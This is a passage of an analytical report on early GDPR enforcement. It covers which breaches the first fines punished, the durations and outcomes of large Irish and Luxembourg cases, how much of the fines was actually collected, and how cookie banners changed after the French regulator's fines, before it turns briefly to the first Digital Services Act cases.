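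The sample omits Portugal's decisions, including the hospital fine, because they were scanned documents that could not be processed. Spain supplied many of the cases, and Germany, where each state has its own authority, is probably underrepresented.

In their first paper, Daigle and Khan, two staff members of the US International Trade Commission, counted 107 fines above €10,000 by March 2020, worth €470 million in total. They wrote in the abstract that authorities imposed few fines in the first year and then became much more aggressive. The €470 million appears to include the fines that Britain proposed against British Airways and Marriott, which make up nearly all of Hilliard's €316 million figure for Britain. If so, about two-thirds of the total was never imposed as proposed.

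*The Changing Tides of Data Protection Regulation and Enforcement in Europe* (Daigle and Khan, 2022) covers the period to December 2021, well beyond the GDPR's first two years, but it helps to show whether the early pattern lasted. It lists Article 5 in 254 fines, Article 6 in 194, Article 32 in 140, Article 13 in 55 and Article 12, on clear communication with people, in 44. The same five articles were also the most cited in Daigle and Khan's first paper.

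The second paper also found that fines for breaches of Articles 12 and 13 were on average more than twice as large as other fines. This could mean that authorities took transparency more seriously than the number of fines suggests, or it could reflect a few very large cases. Ireland's €225 million fine against WhatsApp in 2021, which concerned what the company told people about its use of their data, probably accounts for most of the €266 million that the paper links to Article 13.

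In the first two years, a typical fine hit a small local organisation, while technology companies waited longer for decisions and paid more. Hilliard found that authorities fined schools, taxi firms, restaurants, banks, political campaigns and private individuals, and that service businesses received the most fines. Of the 325 imposed or pending actions where Hilliard could identify the sector, only 48 were against US companies, and 40 of those were still pending. Large technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple were involved in 38 of the 48. The smallest fine against a US technology company was €51,000, more than four times the median for 2019.

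### Did regulators start with paperwork?

Early fines seldom cited the GDPR's purely administrative duties, such as appointing a data protection officer, assessing risks in advance or consulting the authority about them. Only one of the 154 decisions in Ruohonen and Hjerppe's earlier study cited the duties to assess risks and consult the authority. Decisions in the larger sample still rarely cited these duties.

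Failing to cooperate with an authority seems to have been a more common procedural breach. Seventeen of the 294 decisions (6%) cited Article 58, which lists the authorities' powers. Ruohonen and Hjerppe take this as a sign that some organisations refused to cooperate.

Fines under Article 5, the most cited article, may include some for paperwork breaches. The article requires organisations to use data lawfully, fairly and transparently, but its accountability principle also requires them to be able to demonstrate that they comply. An authority can therefore cite Article 5 when it fines a company for secretly selling data or for failing to document its decisions, and counting fines by article does not distinguish between the two.

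In Hilliard's more detailed count, 89 of the 221 fines that cited a particular part of Article 5 (40%) cited lawfulness, fairness and transparency. Another 21% cited security, and 19% cited collecting more data than necessary. That leaves about a fifth for the other four principles (keeping to the original purpose, accuracy, limits on storage, and accountability), so accountability made up at most about a fifth of the Article 5 breaches.

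The count still does not separate substantive breaches from transparency breaches, because the largest group includes both. An authority can cite the same part of Article 5 against a company that had no right to use the data and one that had the right but did not explain how it used the data.

Counting the articles cited can also misrepresent a case. In its Google decision, the CNIL cited Article 6 on legal bases and Articles 12 and 13 on information, so a simple count would classify the case as two-thirds about transparency. But the most serious breach, Google's lack of valid consent, was substantive. The CNIL did not divide the €50 million fine between the breaches, so the fine cannot be used to compare their importance.

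Database errors add to the confusion. The Austrian authority fined the betting café under Articles 5 and 6, and under Austrian law. The CMS database lists only Article 13 and classes the case as a failure to inform people. It also dates the fine 9 December 2018 instead of 12 September, apparently because someone swapped the day and the month. For the kebab restaurant, the database gives "insufficient legal basis" as the violation but does not list Article 6, which sets out the legal bases. Both the Finnish and the American researchers relied on this database. Such errors may cancel out in a large sample, but they matter a great deal when studying only the first few cases.

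The paperwork claim could still be true of warnings and orders. If authorities usually responded to a missing document with one of these and kept fines for worse conduct, paperwork breaches would be common in their files but rare in lists of fines. Austria's many orders fit this explanation, but the available counts do not sort orders by type of breach. The early GDPR record is therefore good evidence about the first fines but much weaker evidence about the first decisions of any kind.

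In their early fines, authorities may have begun with what they could easily see. Anyone could notice a camera that filmed the street. The CNIL found the hidden advertising setting by going through the steps of opening an account. The Portuguese hospital had more than three times as many accounts as doctors. Hilliard similarly argues that security failures cause obvious harm and that companies know what the law expects on security, whereas many other GDPR articles state only general principles.

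### How complaints and breach notices chose the cases

Early enforcement partly reflects what people complained about and what companies had to report. In the first year, most complaints concerned telemarketing, promotional emails and video surveillance, according to The Mac Observer's *GDPR*, which cites the European Commission. Those subjects recur in the fines. Austria's first fines were all about cameras, the Hungarian case began with a camera recording, and Italy's large fine against TIM was about marketing. People complain about what they can see or what annoys them, and they are much less likely to notice that a company lacks a record of its data use or has not appointed a data protection officer. This may be one reason few fines concerned these duties.

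Complaints from individuals also prompted 194 of the 281 cross-border cases that authorities had registered in the Board's first nine months. Only six procedures under the one-stop shop had reached a final decision by then.

Organised groups had more influence than their numbers suggest. Noyb and La Quadrature du Net chose a company and a legal question in advance and filed on behalf of thousands of people, whereas ordinary complainants described personal problems. The groups' complaints against Google led to a fine larger than all the other fines of the first nine months combined. Hilliard credits noyb with much of the activity in Austria, which had more publicly known pending cases than any other country in March 2020.

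Breach notices led authorities to investigate companies' security. When a company reports that hackers have stolen its customers' data, the authority learns when it happened and roughly how many people it affected. The obvious next question is whether the company had protected the data well enough. This helps explain why Article 32 ranked so high. Four of the six especially large fines that Hilliard lists up to March 2020, counting the two British proposals, concerned security at least in part. A law without a duty to report breaches would probably have produced fewer security cases, even if companies' security had been just as bad.

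The Board's figures do not link the origin of a case to its outcome, so they cannot show whether a complaint or a breach notice was more likely to lead to a fine. They also do not show how often authorities acted without either, as the CNPD did after the newspaper article about the hospital. Authorities also planned inspections. In January 2019 the Lithuanian authority published a list of 75 organisations it meant to inspect that year, but in March 2020 Hilliard found no evidence that any further sanctions had followed.

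## How long the large GDPR cases took and how much of the fines survived

The first fines against hospitals, cafés and small firms took a few months. Once the one-stop shop applied, cases against large technology companies usually took about three years or more, and appeals added years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission decides most of these cases. By April 2026 it had collected about 0.5% of the value of the fines it had imposed.

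### One case from complaint to court

noyb complained about Facebook in Austria on 25 May 2018, the same day it complained about Google in France. It made much the same argument, that Facebook made people accept targeted advertising as a condition of using the service. Facebook's European head office is in Dublin, so the Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which examined it alongside a similar complaint about Instagram.

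The Irish authority sent a draft decision to the other authorities in October 2021, more than three years later. The draft accepted Facebook's claim that targeted advertising was part of its contract with users, and mainly criticised Facebook for explaining this unclearly. It proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. Ten authorities objected. The Irish authority could not settle the dispute and took it to the European Data Protection Board, which ruled in December 2022 that the contract did not justify the advertising and that the fine had to rise. On 31 December the Irish authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €390 million for the two services. Meta appealed, and the appeal was still open in April 2026, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list of the penalties it has imposed since 2020.

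Noyb and La Quadrature du Net filed several complaints about advertising and consent that week. The table gives the number of calendar months from complaint to fine.

| Company | Authority that decided | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France, without the one-stop shop | 8 | €50 million |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | 38 | €746 million |
| Facebook and Instagram | Ireland | 55 | €390 million |
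| WhatsApp | Ireland | 56 | €5.5 million |
| LinkedIn | Ireland | 77 | €310 million |

The one-stop shop does not explain the whole difference. The French authority kept its case narrow by checking only what a person sees when setting up an Android phone. The Irish authority was also slow in cases that involved no other country. Its inquiry numbers appear to give the year and month in which each inquiry began. TikTok's contains "21-9", and that inquiry began on 14 September 2021, according to the High Court judgment in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2025).

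The median time to a fine appears to have been about 22 months in 19 cases against Irish hospitals, banks, universities and other local organisations, and about 42 months in 12 cases against international technology companies, including two that ended in autumn 2026. The slowest local case, against the University of Limerick, took 77 months and ended in a fine of €98,000.

### Where the time went

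In a 2020 European Commission survey, most data protection authorities described problems with cross-border cases. *DPAs on the Ground* (Sanchez, 2020) reports that they saw differences between national procedures as the main obstacle. For example, some authorities can settle a complaint, while others must issue a decision. Other authorities blamed slow communication or the shared computer system, which the Irish authority said was hard to search and useless for tracking cases. The Belgian authority warned that local companies were facing penalties for conduct that went unpunished at multinationals.

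The dates of the largest Irish cases suggest that most of the delay came before the other authorities had a draft decision to object to.

| Case | Months from opening to draft | Months from draft to decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| WhatsApp, information for users | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Facebook and Instagram, advertising | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| Meta, transfers of data to the US | 23 | 10 | 33 |
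| TikTok, transfers of data to China | 41 | 2 | 43 |

In all five cases, more than two-thirds of the time passed before the draft decision went out. TikTok's went out on 21 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court grants TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. No other authority objected, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China* reports, so the Irish authority could issue its final decision about two months later. Companies can also cause delay, as when Facebook's court challenge stopped the inquiry into its US transfers for about eight months, until the company lost in May 2021.

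The other four cases went to the Board, and the fine rose each time. The Irish authority had proposed at most $300,000 for Twitter and imposed about $500,000. It had proposed €30 million to €50 million for WhatsApp and imposed €225 million. It had proposed no fine for Meta's data transfers to the US, but the Board's ruling led to a €1.2 billion fine, the largest under the GDPR so far. The dispute stage took less time than the investigations but had a large effect on the fines.

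Finished cases understate how long cases take because the slowest are still open. Newman (2026) reports in *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says* that a member of the Irish authority said in April 2026 that it wanted to finish its "legacy" cases, including a long-running one on Google's advertising. Two old cases ended that autumn. The Data Protection Commission (2020) had opened an inquiry into Google's use of location data on 4 February 2020, after complaints from consumer groups, and it fined Google €403 million in September 2026. In November the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Tinder's owner €11 million in an inquiry it had opened in January 2020.

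### Did authorities move from paperwork to substance?

In the best-known cross-border decisions, regulators seem to have started with paperwork failures and moved on to harder questions. The table lists cases by date of decision and classifies each by its most serious breach. Amazon's duration runs from the complaint and the others' from the opening of the inquiry.

| Decision | Company | What went wrong | Type | Months | Fine |
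|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Twitter | Reported a data breach late and documented it poorly | Procedural | 23 | €450,000 |
| July 2021 | Amazon | No valid legal basis for targeted advertising; poor information | Substantive (also transparency) | 38 | €746 million |
| August 2021 | WhatsApp | Did not explain its use of data properly | Transparency | 32 | €225 million |
| May 2023 | Meta | Sent data to the US without enough protection | Substantive | 33 | €1.2 billion |
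| April 2025 | TikTok | Let staff in China reach users' data without enough protection; did not tell users | Substantive (also transparency) | 43 | €530 million |
| September 2026 | Google | Used location data unlawfully, unfairly and without clear information | Substantive (also transparency) | 79 | €403 million |

The supposed progression from procedural to substantive cases depends almost entirely on Twitter. Amazon's substantive case ended a month before WhatsApp's transparency case, so the order after Twitter is mixed. Twitter's was the only procedural case of the six, and it would have come first one time in six if the order were random.

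The Twitter case began after the Amazon and WhatsApp cases but ended before them. The complaint against Amazon dates from May 2018, and the Irish authority opened the WhatsApp inquiry that December and the Twitter inquiry in January 2019. Authorities had therefore taken on substantive questions before they dealt with Twitter's late notification. The Twitter case probably ended first because it was simple. Twitter had reported the breach itself, and the dispute was mostly about dates and records.

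Procedural cases were not always faster than substantive ones. The Irish authority took only 19 months to fine Meta €265 million after data on some 530 million Facebook users appeared online. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland DPA fines Meta €265 million*, the main failing was that Facebook had not built data protection into its service, which is a substantive breach. The same authority took 40 months to fine Meta €17 million, in March 2022, for being unable to readily show what security measures it had, which is closer to a procedural breach. The first large fine against a technology company outside the one-stop shop, France's fine against Google in 2019, was also for a substantive breach.

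In the TikTok case, the authority imposed €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not telling users about them, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. The transfers, the substantive breach, accounted for 92% of the total.

### How much of the fines survived

Several of the most famous early fines shrank or disappeared.

| Company | First figure | Later figure | Who changed it |
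|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £183 million, proposed July 2019 | £20 million, October 2020 | The British authority |
| Marriott | £99 million, proposed July 2019 | £18.4 million, October 2020 | The British authority |
| 1&1 | €9.55 million, December 2019 | €900,000, November 2020 | A court in Bonn |
| Austrian Post | €18 million, October 2019 | None; court annulled it in late 2020 | Austria's Federal Administrative Court |
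| Amazon | €746 million, July 2021 | None yet; court annulled it in March 2026 | Luxembourg's Administrative Court |

The two British figures from 2019 were only proposals. For British Airways' final penalty, the authority started from £30 million, then took off £6 million for the steps the airline had taken and £4 million because of the pandemic, leaving £20 million. Most of the fall from the proposed £183 million therefore came before the pandemic discount, when the authority reassessed the case.

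The Bonn court agreed that 1&1 had protected its customers poorly, since callers could access an account by giving a name and date of birth. It cut the fine by about 91% because it considered the company's fault minor and the fine disproportionate.

These cases are well known partly because the fines were reduced, so they make reductions look more common than they are. France's Council of State upheld Google's €50 million fine in full in June 2020, 17 months after the CNIL imposed it.

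#### Amazon and the rule on fault

Amazon's case lasted longer in court than with the regulator. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined the company in the summer of 2021. A lower court upheld the fine in March 2025, and the Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026, almost five years after it was imposed.

The higher court agreed that Amazon had no valid legal basis for its targeted advertising and had not informed people properly, according to the CNPD (2026). By the time of the hearing, Amazon had obeyed the order to change its practices. The court annulled only the fine, because of a ruling the EU's Court of Justice made after the authority's decision.

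That ruling concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that the Berlin authority had fined about €14.5 million in 2019 for keeping tenants' data too long. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company directly, without first proving that a particular manager or employee was responsible. But it can do so only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently.

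The second condition is not very demanding. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this, and even if its management did not know about the conduct. An authority must still examine fault and give reasons, which Luxembourg's had not done. It had also failed to carry out a second required analysis, according to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026). The authority's president said in August 2026 that it was preparing a new decision with the other 26 EU authorities, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). The work covers whether Amazon acted negligently or intentionally and whether the fine and other measures are proportionate, but the president could not say when it would finish.

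An Austrian court annulled the Austrian Post fine because the authority had not linked the breach to a particular person. The Court of Justice has since rejected that requirement, so some annulled fines may be reinstated.

The ruling also matters for Ireland, where at least seven of the fines still under appeal in April 2026, worth €2.8 billion in all, date from before December 2023. They are probably safer than Amazon's on this point, because Irish decisions usually discuss whether the company was negligent.

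#### TikTok in the Irish courts

TikTok appealed on 11 grounds, and in June 2026 the Irish High Court rejected most of them. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) reports that the court confirmed that TikTok had not properly checked whether Chinese law protected users' data and had not told users that their data was going to China. But the court also found that the authority had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's new privacy measures made no difference to the remedy. It set aside the orders to change the company's practices and sent them back to the authority.

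Those orders had not taken effect anyway. The High Court had suspended the ban on transfers in November 2025 because it considered the risk to users limited and the harm to TikTok almost impossible to quantify, and the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The High Court dealt with the €530 million in a separate judgment on 30 June 2026.

In the 1&1, Amazon and TikTok cases, the courts agreed that the company had broken the law but objected to the penalty or the orders.

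### What companies have actually paid

Irish law makes fines slow to collect. A fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, even if the company does not appeal, and an appeal delays payment until the appeal ends. The company then has 28 days to pay.

The Irish authority's list, which it updated in April 2026, contains 35 fines worth €4.04 billion. The authority had collected 21 of them, but these were worth only about €20 million, including €17 million from Meta's March 2022 fine. Every fine above €17 million was under appeal.

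Companies and public bodies have mostly paid the small fines, while technology companies have contested the big ones. Twitter, the first large technology company the Irish authority fined, paid its €450,000. Google has challenged its entire €403 million fine in court, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). That fine had raised the total of Ireland's fines to about €4.5 billion by late September, but barely €20 million had been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

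### Total fines and the share of complaints that lead to one

Authorities in the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had imposed fines of about €7.1 billion by 10 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland accounted for 57% of that and had issued eight of the ten largest fines. France came second with €1.1 billion, though its figure may include fines under other privacy rules. Luxembourg came third with €747 million, nearly all of it from the Amazon fine. Without that fine, the total would be about €6.4 billion, most of which depends on Irish appeals. The totals are therefore a much better measure of what authorities have announced than of what companies have lost.

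Hardly any complaints end in a fine. Sanchez found that authorities received 275,557 complaints and imposed 785 fines before 2020, or about one fine for every 350 complaints. The chance that a single complaint led to a fine was even lower, because some fines began with a breach notice or a newspaper article. Hilliard found only 218 public fines for the same period, so the studies of what early fines punished may have missed most of them.

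Ireland's data protection authority concluded 11,734 cases of all kinds in 2025 and imposed four fines, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many complaints end in a settlement between the company and the person who complained. The Irish authority sent other authorities 163 such settlements in cross-border cases that year, 41% more than in 2024, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

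### New deadlines for cross-border cases

The EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 to speed up cross-border cases, and it applies from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. It also sets common rules on which complaints must be accepted and when companies and complainants can comment, and it lets authorities settle simple complaints early.

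None of the five Irish cases whose stages appear above would have met the 15-month deadline. The cases on Twitter, WhatsApp and Meta's US transfers would have met the extended deadline of 27 months, while the advertising and TikTok cases would have missed it by more than a year. The regulation sets no deadline for the courts, which spent 56 months on Amazon's fine before annulling it.

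## How early GDPR enforcement changed what companies did

Companies changed a good deal in May 2018, before any authority had fined anyone under the GDPR. Later enforcement seems to have had a narrower effect. After France's CNIL fined Google and Facebook at the end of 2021 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, many websites added a button for refusing them.

The effect of a law is easy to confuse with the effect of enforcing it. A company that rewrote its privacy policy in 2018 may have feared a fine, wanted to obey the law or copied its competitors. Good evidence that a particular case caused a change would show that companies changed soon after it, in the way it demanded, while similar companies beyond its reach did not. Few studies come close to showing this. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed research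 on EU data protection law from 1995 to March 2022 and found the evidence widely scattered.

Most of the evidence on companies' behaviour is about websites, because researchers can load thousands of them automatically and record what a visitor would see. Much of this evidence concerns cookies, small files that a website or its partners store in a visitor's browser, often to track that person from site to site.

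### What changed when the law arrived

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) used automatic scans and manual checks to follow the 500 most popular websites in each of the then 28 EU member states, more than 6,500 in all, from January to October 2018. By the end of May, the share of sites with a privacy policy had risen 4.9 percentage points to 84.5%, and the share with a cookie notice had risen from 46.1% to 62.1%. Each share rose only about one more point over the following months.

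Half of the websites updated their privacy policies in May 2018, although they had had two years to prepare. Most sites told visitors more about tracking without reducing it. Only 147 sites stopped using tracking tools, and only 37 began to ask for explicit consent before switching them on.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, videos and social media buttons, and that often receive data about the sites' visitors. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, connecting as if from France. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%, most of which came within days of the deadline.

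By the end of the year the average was back to its starting level. Only advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, stayed noticeably lower. After falling by 24%, they were still 6% below their old level in December. The sites had also favoured the largest suppliers. When a site that used both Google's advertising service and a rival dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

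Johnson and colleagues trust the first week's fall in vendor use more than the recovery. They had no comparison group, because the GDPR also affected websites outside Europe, and vendor use was already growing by about 6% a year. At that rate, ordinary growth would explain about a fifth of the recovery. Only a third of the vendor links that sites cut in the first week were back by December, and most of the growth came from vendors the sites had not used before.

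Automatic scans can also mislead. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) reports that one public archive seems to show a sudden drop in tracking after May 2018 only because its software never accepts cookie banners and so misses the trackers that load after acceptance. Johnson and colleagues' software did not accept banners either, but they argue that this mattered little in 2018 because most sites loaded their vendors without waiting for an answer.

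The threat of a fine may have changed what companies did before any actual fine did. Websites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as websites with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues speculate that this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a site with few European readers risked as large a fine as one with many, and had less to lose by cutting vendors. This explanation fits the timing, since authorities imposed no precedent-setting fines for such practices on websites until December 2020.

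### Cookie banners that broke the rules

The EU had required consent for most cookies since 2009 under the ePrivacy Directive, a separate law on privacy in electronic communications, but many websites ignored the requirement. *Uncovering the Flop of the EU Cookie Law* (2017) found that 54% of the websites in one sample set tracking cookies without showing any banner. The GDPR then set a stricter standard for what counts as consent, including for cookies.

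Banners became common, but many did not offer a real choice. In 2020 Nouwens and colleagues examined banners from the leading suppliers on the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that about 50.1% of these banners had no "reject all" button and 74.3% hid it one step further in. The second figure is probably a share of the banners that did have the button, since the two add up to more than 100%.

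The longest record comes from *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, in which Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used two web archives to reconstruct how 11,364 websites in 30 European countries looked at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Of the 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout, 73 (2.94%) offered both an "accept" and a "reject" option at the start, and 760 (30.66%) did at the end. In a manual check of 500 websites, the software found only about half of the banners that a person could see, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages at any one point.

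Other audits found different levels of compliance because they used different samples and tests. Dimova and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Nouwens and others, in which only 15% of banners met the GDPR's minimum requirements, and a 2024 audit by Bouhoula and others, in which 72.2% of websites broke at least one requirement. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reports that 60.6% of EU websites offered both buttons on the first page of the banner. A website can offer both buttons and still break the rules, for example by setting tracking cookies before the visitor has chosen.

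### The French cookie fines

The CNIL's action on cookies is the clearest case of enforcement that changed what companies did. The CNIL based its fines on the ePrivacy rules, not directly on the GDPR. Its draft recommendation, published in January 2020, had already placed cookie consent under Article 82 of the French data protection act, which puts the ePrivacy rules into French law (CNIL, 2020). The GDPR's one-stop shop does not cover those rules, so the CNIL could fine Google and Facebook itself instead of leaving the cases to the Irish regulator.

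The CNIL published rules, gave companies time to adapt and then fined some of them. In its final recommendation in October 2020, it advised websites to put a "refuse all" button beside "accept all" (CNIL, 2020). The table lists the CNIL's main steps alongside what Dimova and colleagues measured on French websites and what Johnson and colleagues measured on their international sample, viewed from France. A dash means neither group measured the response to that step separately.

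| Date | What the CNIL did | What websites did next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Published a draft recommendation | No comparable rise in reject buttons |
| October 2020 | Published the final rules and recommendation | – |
| December 2020 | Fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for setting cookies without consent | – |
| End of March 2021 | Ended the period for adapting | No comparable rise in reject buttons; vendors per site fell 3.55% in four weeks |
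| July 2021 | Fined the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000 | – |
| 31 December 2021 | Fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them | 16.08% more websites had a reject button by March 2022, and another 21.69% by September |

French websites added the reject button in large numbers only after the CNIL fined two famous companies for not having one. They had not done so when the CNIL recommended the button or when the time for adapting ran out. The changes in 2022 came in two waves, the second after Google announced in April that it would redesign its own banner.

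The effect spread beyond the two companies and beyond France. Google changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. Because of the fines, one supplier of cookie banners added a "Reject All" button in August 2022 for all visitors covered by the GDPR, according to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024). Visitors chose it in 20% of cases.

Dimova and colleagues conclude, however, that website owners, rather than banner suppliers, made most of the changes. They found similar improvements on websites that bought a banner and on websites that built their own. Even in 2024, 55% of sites using the supplier Cookiebot had a reject button, compared with 13% of those using a free tool called Cookies Consent.

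The French figures warrant caution. Only 81 French websites in the sample had a banner throughout the six years, and 137 had one at the end, so at most a few dozen sites account for the jump. One of the researchers works at the CNIL. The CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) also credits the authority's plan with a substantial impact, but the CNIL was judging its own work.

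The CNIL also put pressure on organisations by sending 94 formal notices after the period for adapting ended, according to DataGuidance's *France*. Johnson and colleagues count about 70 notices and penalties between 2020 and July 2021. Many of the notices therefore probably went out before the jump and did not cause it on their own.

In May 2021, noyb also sent complaints to about 500 websites that used the banner supplier OneTrust, giving them a chance to fix their banners before it complained to the authorities. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% had fixed their banners by August. But noyb still filed 422 formal complaints that month, so the 42% probably counts individual faults, not whole websites. Among all the OneTrust banners in the study, the share with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

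Websites across Europe added reject buttons fastest in 2022, after the French fines, and from December 2023 to September 2024. The second increase was slightly larger, although no similarly famous case preceded it. Dimova and colleagues suggest that new guidance from the European Data Protection Board in October 2023 may have helped.

The French story is more convincing when compared with the CNIL's first Google case. In its January 2019 decision, the CNIL criticised Google's "More options" button. Websites could have taken this as a warning about their own banners, but few added a reject button over the next year and a half. That decision concerned Android phones, whereas the December 2021 decisions concerned a missing feature that nearly every website could check for and add.

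In September 2025, however, the CNIL fined Google another €325 million over cookies and fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million, according to its *Cookies and tracking devices*. A company can fix the fault identified in one decision and still break the same rules in another way.

### Repeated mistakes over the right to erasure

Outside cookies, the best evidence on whether companies learn from each other's cases concerns the right to erasure, which lets people ask an organisation to delete their data. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, collected 4,206 enforcement decisions from the GDPR's first five years and found 205 that cited this right. In 54 of these the organisation never answered the request, in 25 it answered late, and in 78 it misjudged whether an exception allowed it to keep the data.

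They found that all 40 decisions from the sixth year fitted a type of failure they had already identified, and that 32 closely matched an earlier case. In those 32 cases, the organisation could have avoided the penalty or warning if it had known about the earlier case and fixed the same fault. The sixth year also had about as many decisions as the average year before it (41), so the total shows no sign of improvement.

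This is weak evidence that enforcement failed, because nobody knows how many people asked for erasure each year or how many requests were mishandled. If requests doubled while the number of decisions stayed level, companies may have become better at handling them. Some of the conduct behind the sixth year's decisions may also have happened before the earlier decisions that could have served as a warning. Still, the repetition suggests that organisations do not reliably learn from decisions against others. About 55% of the decisions in the first five years were warnings or criticisms without a fine, which other companies may never have noticed.

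### Why companies fixed some things and not others

One theory is that companies respond to visible cases by fixing visible things. A reject button is easy to add, and any visitor, campaigner or regulator can see whether a site has one. The 2025 banner audit suggests that most websites quickly comply when a ruling condemns a particular design. Less visible practices have been harder to change. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that many sites keep collecting data after visitors refuse.

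The evidence fits this theory best, but visible changes are also easier for researchers to measure, so they could have missed improvements in how companies store, share or delete data. Visibility alone was not enough to change what companies did. The Irish and Dutch authorities criticised websites for loading trackers before visitors consented, which anyone with the right software can detect, but the practice remained common. Reject buttons spread after the CNIL had both identified the fault and fined well-known companies for it.

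Another theory is that slow cases lead companies to delay compliance. Half of the websites in Degeling and colleagues' study did not update their policies until the last month, and most French websites added the button only after a fine. This suggests that companies put off costly changes until they must make them. But slow cases cannot explain why vendor use recovered in the second half of 2018, because nobody knew yet that the large GDPR cases would take years. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the lack of enforcement in 2018 may have encouraged the recovery, though they could not observe what companies expected.

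A third possibility is that companies respond to how strict they expect their national regulator to be. Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries and found more reject buttons where authorities had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation with published guidance was stronger, at 0.62. These correlations do not show which came first, and a country that cares about privacy may have both an active authority and careful companies.

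Individual countries also fit the pattern poorly. In September 2024, 61% of banners in Denmark had a reject option, the highest share, although the Danish authority had no recorded cookie fines. Spain had the most cases, 74, and 43% of its banners had a reject option. Slovakia's share was almost the same as Spain's, with no recorded cases and no guidance of its own. Changes that large companies made across the EU could explain some of this, since a Slovak visitor to Google saw the banner that Google had introduced because of the French fines.

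Johnson and colleagues tested the same idea with a 2008 survey in which 4,835 organisations judged how strict their national regulator was. Websites with mainly EU visitors added back fewer vendors during 2018 if their regulator had a strict reputation. The difference was modest and no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other website features, such as traffic and advertising. A ten-year-old survey is also a poor guide to what website owners expected in 2018. National strictness probably matters somewhat, but these studies do not show how much.

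### What would show an effect of enforcement

Comparing countries that acted early with countries that acted late may not show the effect of enforcement. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compares visits to two groups of websites: those whose main European audience was in countries where authorities had acted by the end of 2018, and those whose main European audience was in countries where authorities acted later or not at all. Visits fell in both groups, even before the later authorities had acted, and after 18 months the falls were about the same size. The researchers therefore do not treat the comparison as a measure of enforcement's effect.

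A better study would track the same websites every month, starting well before a surprise decision, and compare those within the authority's reach with similar ones outside it. The two groups would need to have been changing at the same rate before the decision. The main weakness of this design is that a decision can also affect websites in the comparison group. After the French cookie fines, Google changed its banner across the EU, including on websites in other countries, so the comparison would make the fines look less effective than they were.

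Comparing different faults on the same websites would help separate the effect of the fines from a general rise in concern about privacy. If reject buttons spread after the fines while tracking before consent stayed the same, the fines would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would need software that clicks "reject" and then records which trackers still load.

An experiment would be the most convincing design. An authority could find 2,000 websites without a reject button, choose 1,000 at random and send them a warning. If 40% of the warned websites and 25% of the others had added the button six months later, the warning would have raised the share of websites with a reject button by about 15 percentage points. Noyb's campaign could not provide such an estimate because it had no randomly chosen comparison group.

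The same experiment could test whether the choice of cases affects what companies fix. The authority could warn half of the chosen websites about the missing button and the other half about trackers that load before consent, then check every site for both faults. If each group fixed only the fault in its own letter, the order in which companies fix faults would depend largely on which ones the authority pursues first.

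## First cases under other regimes

Four other enforcement records show what regulators did first with new powers or a new technology. The European Commission, which has a role in enforcing the AI Act, also enforces two recent laws on large technology companies. National product inspectors were the model for the AI Act's market surveillance authorities. Data protection authorities have already fined AI companies under the GDPR, and New York City has regulated hiring algorithms since 2023.

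### The first Digital Services Act cases

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission supervises online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. *The Digital Service's Act Main Character* (Peers, 2025) describes the steps in a DSA case, from a request for information to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These steps are nearly the same as those in an AI Act case.

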